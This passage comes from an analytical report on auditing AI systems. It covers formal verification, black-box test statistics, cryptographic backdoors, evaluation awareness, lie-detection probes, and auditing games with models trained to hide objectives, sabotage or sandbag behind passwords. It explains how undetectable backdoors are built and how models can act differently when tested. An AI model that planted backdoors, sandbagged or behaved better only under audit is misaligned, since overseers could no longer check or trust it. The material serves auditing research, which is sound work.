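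Reasoning about uncertain facts can also take too long. For 600 statements, each true or false, a full table of probabilities has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. Grosof proposes exploiting structure among the statements to avoid this. If they form 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries. But independence is also an assumption. If one flood damaged two beams and the system puts them in separate groups, it will underestimate the chance that both are cracked.

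DARPA requires CLARA's systems to be "fully verifiable" and to make no more errors than the best existing ones. The systems must also show their reasoning in layers, with no step expanding into more than ten others. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a bidder asked whether logical proofs were enough to show that people could understand a system. DARPA replied that it did not expect the research teams to need approval for studies on human subjects. DARPA will judge CLARA's explanations largely by their form, whereas XAI relied on thousands of participants. An auditor may have to test separately whether a bridge engineer, for example, can follow a proof.

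DARPA (2026) amended the solicitation to move the planned start to 22 June 2026. The schedule allows 15 months for the first phase and 9 for the second, so the first full assessment is not due until the autumn of 2027.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research much as DARPA does, began a more ambitious programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

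ARIA has since cancelled funding for a team to train special models for the task. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying for special ones. His successor, Nora Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

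ARIA's proofs mostly concern what an AI produces, not the AI itself. Dalrymple's leading example is a firewall, a program that decides which network connections to allow. A language model could write the firewall along with a proof that it blocks every forbidden connection. A small, separate program then checks each step of the proof. The auditor has to trust the checker and the definition of "forbidden", but can ignore the language model's weights, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it.

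There is good evidence that formal verification works for ordinary software. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood prolonged red-team attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

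Ammann also wants guarantees for machines controlled by neural networks, but a direct proof may not be feasible. Her programme therefore looks for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a drone's distance d from its course every second. Then d² falls to a quarter of its value every second, and the drone must return towards its course. The checker only has to confirm that d² always falls. For a real controller, a second neural network may have to learn a quantity that can take the place of d², but the check does not depend on how that network found it.

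### Properties without a specification

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove, but the properties auditors care about often lack one. The road department wants a classifier that finds cracks, but nobody can define a crack as a condition on pixel values, and such a definition would make a learned classifier unnecessary. Robustness proofs avoid this problem because they show only that the label stays the same when a given photograph changes slightly. Honesty and sensible advice from a language model are even harder to specify. ANSR's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defines trust as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task", according to CSIAC.

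Defenders of formal methods reply that a partial specification still excludes some failures. Grosof suggests a rule that a weapon system must not strike a target too close to a school bus. Designers could prove that the system never fires within 500 metres of anything its sensors identify as a school bus. The proof would not help if the sensors mistook the bus for a lorry, but it would rule out the planning program firing near a bus that the sensors had correctly identified. The auditor could then concentrate on tests to estimate how often the sensors miss a bus.

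The road department could similarly require the software to send a photograph to an engineer unless the classifier's score for "sound" is above 0.99. That rule sits in ordinary code, so a programmer can verify it without understanding the weights. It would prevent the system from clearing a bridge on a lower score, but the classifier could still miss a crack and give a score above 0.99. The proof's value therefore depends on how many of the classifier's misses come with scores below that threshold, which only tests on real bridges can show.

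Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. Some of these are not technical, such as how large a risk of harm the public should accept. She also notes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have been given. The bridge vendor could prove a property of one set of weights and install another. Cryptographic methods might let the vendor show that the installed weights match those in the proof without revealing either set, but Ammann thinks these methods need further work before they can do this at the scale required.

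## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone

Many of the tools that DARPA and IARPA paid for need a model's weights. The road department and most outside researchers cannot see the weights, so they have to work with black-box access, meaning only the model's inputs and outputs.

### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, mainly because it produces evidence about the particular system that people will use. Access to the training data cannot do this, because the same photographs can produce many different classifiers, depending on the design, settings and random starting weights, and these may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. A description of the training procedure leaves the same uncertainty. Cen and Alur compare a black-box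 audit to a crash test, which shows how a car behaves in a collision without anyone inspecting its parts.

An auditor who uses only inputs and outputs can test a system before anyone relies on it, including on situations that have not yet occurred. The same test still works after the vendor changes the model's architecture, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form. It costs less than inspecting the model's internals, so the auditor can repeat it often. The vendor can also keep its code and weights private, but this protection is incomplete. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract training data and build copies of a model.

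Black-box access is often enough to measure error rates or decisions by group. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate the tool's selection rate for applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divide each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get its impact ratio.

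Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, below the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. An auditor can calculate this without the tool's weights, but needs enough applicants to tell a real difference from chance. With 1,000 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in selection rates is about 5 to 13 percentage points. With 100 in each group and the same rates, it is about −3 to 21, so the tool might not favour men at all.

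The New York rules also show how a black-box audit can fail for lack of data. Auditors must normally use records of the tool's past decisions, and they may not guess an applicant's race or sex when the record omits it. If an employer never collected this information, the auditor may have too few usable records and have to construct test applications instead. Cen and Alur warn that different ways of constructing them could produce very different results.

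Auditors can also send pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. A person who hears only one excuse cannot disprove it, so campaigners send several people who differ only in the feature they suspect the bouncer is using. Likewise, if a lender accepts one of two applications that differ only in the applicant's age and rejects the other, then age affected the decision, whatever explanation the lender gives.

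Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which can matter in court. But they claim the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim depends on assumptions about the tests and the system's owner, some of which often fail.

### What a clean record proves

If two applications differ only in a forbidden feature and get different outcomes, the lender must have used that feature, but a hundred such pairs with matching outcomes do not prove that it didn't. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often the outcomes differ. They trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, then replaced sensitive details in real profiles with those of other customers. Replacing the entry for sex and marital status changed the networks' decisions in only 0.27% of cases.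 Replacing that entry along with employment, age and foreign status changed them in 4.25%.

If a system fails in a share p of its uses, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who sees no failures in n tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure probability p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

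After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the system ten million times, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one failure in ten million uses, the auditor would need 30 million tests without a failure.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6. An auditor of the German credit models would need about 106 pairs to expose the use of all four features and about 1,700 to expose the use of sex and marital status alone. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555, which match a confidence level of 99.9% rather than the 99% they state. Even the smaller numbers may be too many for an outside auditor, because online services can limit or block users who send many queries.

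The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the road department tests the classifier on 10,000 photographs of only 40 bridges. If the classifier always recognises or always misses the cracks in a particular kind of concrete, the photographs of one bridge amount to little more than one test. With n = 40, the bound is 7.5% instead of 0.03%.

### Tests that do not resemble use

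The failure rate p is defined for a particular mix of inputs. The 3/n bound holds for the system in use only if the auditor draws the tests from the same mix that the system will receive.

Suppose the department tests the classifier only on photographs of dry concrete, but 2% of the photographs it later collects show wet steel, on which the classifier fails 10% of the time. Wet steel alone then causes failures in 0.2% of all uses, or 20,000 in ten million. The 10,000 tests without a failure seemed to limit the total to 3,000, but that limit, though calculated correctly, applies only to photographs of dry concrete.

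Vadlamani and colleagues give several reasons why real use comes to differ from the tests. The data may change over time, people may alter their behaviour in response to the system, and they may find uses that the developer did not expect. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, as an example of unexpected use. A language model's users also differ from one another. Teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software send it very different prompts, so an average failure rate over all tasks may describe neither group well.

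They therefore propose that auditors keep testing systems after release and repeatedly estimate the risk that a system breaks a stated limit. This would catch some changes that a single audit misses. But the auditor still needs to find out which outputs were wrong, and that information may arrive late or never. If the classifier labels a cracked bridge "sound", the department may not learn of the mistake until an engineer next visits the bridge.

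### Searching for a rare trigger

The bound also covers only failures that turn up by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of past customers and is satisfied with its accuracy. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves. Hardly any ordinary application contains the right digits, so the bank's sample almost certainly won't include one.

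An auditor who suspects a trigger could try to search for it. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of four. The number of possible triggers is:

50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸

Trying all the prompts at a million a second would take about 200,000 years. A billion chosen at random would have less than one chance in six billion of including the right one.

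These figures describe a blind search. An auditor can narrow the search if the model's outputs contain hints, as with the TrojAI model that completed its own trigger after one word. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under a common assumption in cryptography, a backdoor need not leave any such hint.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Their proof starts from a definition. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which gives each input the label 1 or −1. The attacker's procedure produces another classifier, h̃, together with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that receives the opposite label:

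h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

|Pr[A accepts h̃] − Pr[A accepts h]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in A's access to the classifier.

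The black-box theorem covers every kind of classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Most cryptographers believe this assumption, and much of modern cryptography depends on it, but nobody has proved it.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the original classifier, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid and the system returns the original classifier's answer, but when the signature is valid it returns whatever label the attacker chose. An auditor who found an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers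 disagree would have forged a signature, so no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor.

An attacker could encode a signature in a digital photograph by changing the brightness of a few thousand pixels by a single step, which nobody would see. A contractor who sends image files to the road department could do this, but one who can only put stickers on the bridge probably could not, because the angle and the light would change each pixel by more than one step. The department would therefore reduce the risk by taking the photographs itself.

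Goldwasser and colleagues allow that someone with the weights may notice the signature checker, though even that person could not find an input that sets it off. In their white-box theorem, the backdoor is hidden from that person too, but the theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that appears random but contains a secret pattern. No efficient test can find the pattern, even with all the weights and training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think. Some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem.

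The attacker activates the lattice backdoor by adding the same key to any input, so anyone who sees a photograph before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version and recover the key. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because seeing signed photographs does not help anyone forge a new signature.

These theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one. Developers also train all the layers of modern image classifiers and language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the lattice backdoor would survive such training. They do prove that a developer can rewrite any network so that the usual training method no longer changes it, which would prevent a customer from removing a signature backdoor by training the model further with that method.

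*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on attackers who can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data. If 1,000 such examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. So if a trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacked model, and the attacker cannot plant it with poisoned labels.

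Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it depended on a problem designed to be hard to learn. The result offers little help to the road department because it does not apply to a vendor who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than finding out whether a model has one.

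The department might be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, since noise of a few brightness steps would destroy a signature that relies on single steps. But an attacker who expects the noise can use larger changes or an error-correcting code, and much stronger noise might hide the cracks too.

### Whether the audited system is the deployed one

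Even perfect tests are of little use if the auditor tests the wrong system. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. The inspectors measured the emissions accurately, but in a mode the cars rarely used on the road. Vadlamani and colleagues cite this case and an older dispute between Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over a software speed test.

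If the classifier ran on the bridge vendor's own server, the vendor could easily recognise the auditor's account and send those photographs to a slower, more careful model, or even to a person. Let f be the system that serves customers and g the system that answers the auditor. The audit establishes the values g(x₁) to g(x_N), which don't show that f and g are the same. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the vendor might update the classifier a week after the audit, and the verdict would then apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

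Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers use software to pose as ordinary users of an online platform. The road department could similarly mix photographs with known answers into its inspectors' daily work and compare the results with those of the announced audit. A clear difference would show that the vendor was treating the announced audit specially. Matching results would be good evidence that it was not, but only if the vendor could not identify the disguised tests. Le Merrer and Trédan built some of their credit profiles from real customers' details because a service might recognise randomly generated profiles as artificial.

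Checking that the software in use is the software that was audited is much easier when the customer runs it on its own computers. The department could keep a copy of the file that the auditor tested and check that its inspectors use the same one, without looking inside it. If the software contacts the vendor's server while it runs, this check is not enough. Cryptographic proofs of a model's identity could cover that case, but they need the vendor's cooperation.

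### Evaluation awareness

Even if its developer is honest, a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Test prompts often differ in style from ordinary ones, and a model that has learned the difference may respond to it. One model may behave better because it treats the prompt as a test, while another may behave worse because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

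In 2025, researchers began to measure systematically whether models can tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best ROC-AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent. The same year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found remarks about possibly being tested in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

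*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and repeats the measurement on newer models. It uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would be. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Across the 12 models tested, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so models released since then may well do better still.

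Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. It recognises 90% of tests, but it also mistakes 20% of real uses for tests. An auditor would see it misbehave in 0.1% of tests, while it would misbehave in 0.8% of real uses. The audit would therefore underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in real use by a factor of eight. Running more tests of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

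It is less clear how often models act on this ability. Li and colleagues asked models whether each transcript came from a test, and a model that can answer that question may not consider it unprompted. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, if the models answered honestly. The scores can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. On some programming and office tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always identified the transcript as a test when asked about its origin, but hardly ever when asked about the motive behind the request. Still, experiments that changed models' internal signals of awareness of being tested also changed their behaviour on safety tests, so auditors have reason to take the problem seriously.

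The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use, for instance by basing them on real conversations, but checking whether this works is also difficult. Li and colleagues had models score how much transcripts looked like real use. Among real-use transcripts, which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judging model found those from Claude models more like real use. Replacing up to nine messages at the end of a conversation with newly generated ones did not remove the effect. An auditor who compares test prompts with another company's conversations may therefore be measuring differences in writing style.

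### Trading access for data and compute

If a vendor allows an auditor only black-box access, the auditor might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured when this works in a paper dated 25 November 2026. They describe an auditor's resources with three quantities. The level of access, ℓ, is 0 when the auditor sees only the output. Higher levels add the model's raw score or output probabilities, then its hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output. The amount of data, n, is the number of queries or transcripts. The amount of compute, p, is the number of weights in a "probe", a second neural network that the researchers train to carry out the audit.

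For each combination, they trained probes and recorded the best result:

P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score that any of the probes reached with those resources

They then drew curves through the combinations of access and data that gave equal scores. If a curve includes both a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data, the auditor can substitute data for access, or access for data.

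The first of their three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups a = 1 and a = 0:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between groups and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This supports the case for black-box audits of group differences. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who wants a better estimate should first ask for more queries.

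The second task was a version of the identity problem. A dishonest developer receives an input x but returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose the second input to resemble x but receive the opposite label with similar confidence. Probes that saw only the label could not tell honest responses from swapped ones, and their ROC-AUC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the ROC-AUC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05.

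"Cracked" is a possible label for any photograph, so nobody can tell from a single label which photograph the vendor used. The probes in this task were applied to one response at a time and had to work on classifiers that were not used in their training. The road department would often be better off, because it can send photographs whose correct labels it knows and measure the classifier's accuracy, which would fall if the vendor swapped enough answers. Swaps made only to hide mistakes would be much harder to detect, since they would make the system look more accurate than it is.

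The third task was to use probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and the probe received the question and the reply but not that instruction. More data considerably improved probes without access to the hidden layers, but did not fully replace that access. These probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes given the layer nearest the output averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Layers further inside added almost nothing on average.

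The probes scored lower on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as when a model denied knowing an answer. With the most data and full access, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details of the original instruction to deceive. An auditor who relies on such a detector would therefore need to know what kinds of lie it was trained on, whatever the level of access.

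Goyal and colleagues present the work as a study for researchers to run in advance, since a real auditor would rarely have the labelled examples that the probes need. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and artificial data, so the exact exchange rates may not apply to photographs of bridges. Better audit methods could also achieve more with the same resources. But the published curves use the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, so the probes look somewhat better than an auditor should expect from a single attempt.

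## What auditors gain from access to the inside of a model and its developer

In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to a model's hidden layers hardly improved estimates of a fairness gap but helped detect lies. Some developers have claimed that looking inside is never the best method. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output testing.

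Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a clean test record is weak evidence and that black-box tests cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outside auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody later steals the model and runs it without the filter.

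### Searching with gradients

With the weights, software can calculate the gradient (how much a slight change moves the score) for every pixel of a photograph at once, by the same method that training uses. To make the bridge classifier miss a crack, an auditor can then shift every pixel in the direction that lowers the score for "cracked":

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x))

Here s(x) is the score for "cracked", ∇s(x) is the list of gradients, sign(·) keeps only whether each gradient is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the change. Suppose the photograph has a million pixels, and changing the brightness of any one pixel by one step moves the score by 0.000002. If the effects simply add up, changing every pixel by two steps in the right direction lowers the score by 4. If an auditor without gradients chooses the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically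 moves by about 0.004, a thousandth as much.

That auditor could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and checking the score, but a single estimate would take about a million queries. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. Other black-box attacks use gradients from a different model. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model, then tried them on the closed ones.

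The advantage is smaller for language models, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box attacks are competitive there, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They still want gradient searches because these find different failures, such as those triggered by strings of gibberish that no person would think to type. They also suggest changing the model's activations directly, since these are numbers and can be changed in small steps. But an auditor who finds a failure this way still has to check whether any real prompt would produce those activations.

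### Reading activations

An auditor can also look for information in the activations with a probe, usually a simple formula that the auditor fits to examples:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations at one layer, and the auditor chooses the w values and b so that the score is high for examples with some property and low for the rest.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only compare the answers it gives to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to train a probe on the model's internal activations to tell the two groups apart. If no probe can do so, that is better evidence than any number of matching answers that the chatbot treats the groups the same.

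A probe may detect the user's politics in a model even if they don't affect its answer, and it may fail only because its formula is too simple. To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, much as Bau and colleagues switched off units in their scene classifier.

### Fine-tuning and the developer's records

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often keep the ability to fulfil them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers undid nearly all of this safety training by fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what the model could do for someone who stole its weights, or for a customer allowed to fine-tune it. Auditors do not always need the weights to do this. OpenAI, for example, let customers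 fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online interface.

A developer's documents save auditors time and suggest where to look. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor with their code can start from those settings. Internal test results let the auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test. Training data can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. Researchers who examined widely used image and text collections found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether the developer knew of a problem and how it responded.

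In the bridge example, the vendor's records might show that a single engineer labelled all the training photographs and marked hairline cracks as "sound". Searching the weights would not reveal this as directly. If the same engineer also labelled the vendor's test photographs, its figure of 95 cracks in 100 would reflect the same mistake.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite comes from studies of individual techniques. An auditing game instead tests whether a whole audit works. One team trains a model to have a flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

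In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers are graded. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. One model and four teams are too few to show which tools work best in general, and people who have learned the objective cannot repeat the test.

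Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using two alternative methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 runs on each model with each tool. In each run it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

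| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

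The three best tools are all black-box. The best one removes the usual divisions between the user's messages and the chatbot's replies and has the model continue a piece of plain text, which can reveal things the model has learned not to mention as an assistant. A second language model helps by writing many varied prompts. Without this helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. An ordinary chat window offers none of these tools, so an auditor who has been promised black-box access should ask whether it includes them.

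The white-box tools gave mixed results. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, which researchers try to label with a concept, and each a is the strength of that pattern. Most strengths are zero for any given text, so the auditor has only a few labels to read. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and regulation, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with those hints. Two of the tools that used a helper model did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16.

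The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. They lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession.

Steering towards honesty did the most harm. The researchers subtracted the model's activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones and added the difference to its activations as it replied. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In another case, the autoencoder showed the agent features about the format of programming problems. These were directly relevant because the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent did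 not work out what they meant.

The training data explains much of the difference between models. When the agent used text completion and a helper, it succeeded in over 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles that training. In another test, the agent had a model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed to its secret favouritism. Both tools recover traces of the training data indirectly. An auditor with outside-the-box access could read the documents, which describe the behaviour in plain words.

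These percentages are useful for comparing tools, but not for predicting how often an audit would succeed. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often an auditor would make a false accusation, and a real auditor can't make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour added by brief training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually. A more capable agent might make better use of the white-box tools.

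Knowing how a developer uses its model can matter as much as seeing inside it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. One of the company's researchers then had two hours to distinguish them from two models that had not been trained to sabotage, using about 2,100 test conversations produced by an automated tool. He classified all five correctly. The tool's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs, because summarising and averaging thousands of conversations obscured the ones that showed sabotage.

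The saboteur models rarely did anything egregious outside Anthropic's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that these models would be hard to tell from innocent ones without test material based on that work. An outside auditor would need Anthropic to supply that material.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could pass a test of dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether auditors could detect this. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Unlike the game by Marks and colleagues, theirs included models that were not sandbagging. The attacking team gave odd habits to some of these models to make them look as if they were.

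The attackers prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. One of these, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password, but answered 8 without it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the instructions for using software tools.

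The auditors had the weights from the start, but for the first 160 person-hours they could not train the models or use gradients. They read test transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, and the only model they said should be deployed, Cedar, was in fact sandbagging.

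Nothing in the transcripts exposed Cedar, because its mistakes were those of a real, weaker model. Prompting also misled the auditors, because innocent models sometimes did better after irrelevant prompts, and one of them improved more than Cedar did.

The probes were more promising. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from the same model told to play a dishonest one, and Cedar scored high across many tests. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, partly because harmless habits also affected the scores. For example, the attackers had taught one innocent model to overuse double negatives because they had seen that this could distort such probes' results. Auditors also have to defend their verdicts to other people, which is hard to do with an unexplained number from inside a model.

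In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test task and then repeated the test. Cedar improved so much that they correctly identified it. They also stopped suspecting one of the innocent models. But they now cleared Oak, which they had caught before, so the total rose only to two out of five. They hadn't had time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and training it on other tasks did not restore its hacking ability. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking exercise after the game, its success rate on the exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

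A higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging, because fine-tuning also teaches the model. One model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on a set of science questions after training on one solution, and the auditors still suspected it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove any sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not anyone can prove it was there. The auditor then reports the higher score.

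This is the best experimental support for Casper's argument about fine-tuning, though it comes from one team of auditors and a few models. Passwords may also be easier to defeat than a model's own reasoning about when to underperform. The recommended remedy needs a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

### Investigating an incident

After something goes wrong, investigators want to know what the system did and why, but their access limits what they can learn. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised payment. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the assistant consulted, so it can check whether someone tampered with them. Only the company that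 made the model can check whether poisoned training data was to blame. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs may have to build and experiment on a substitute model, which supports much weaker conclusions.

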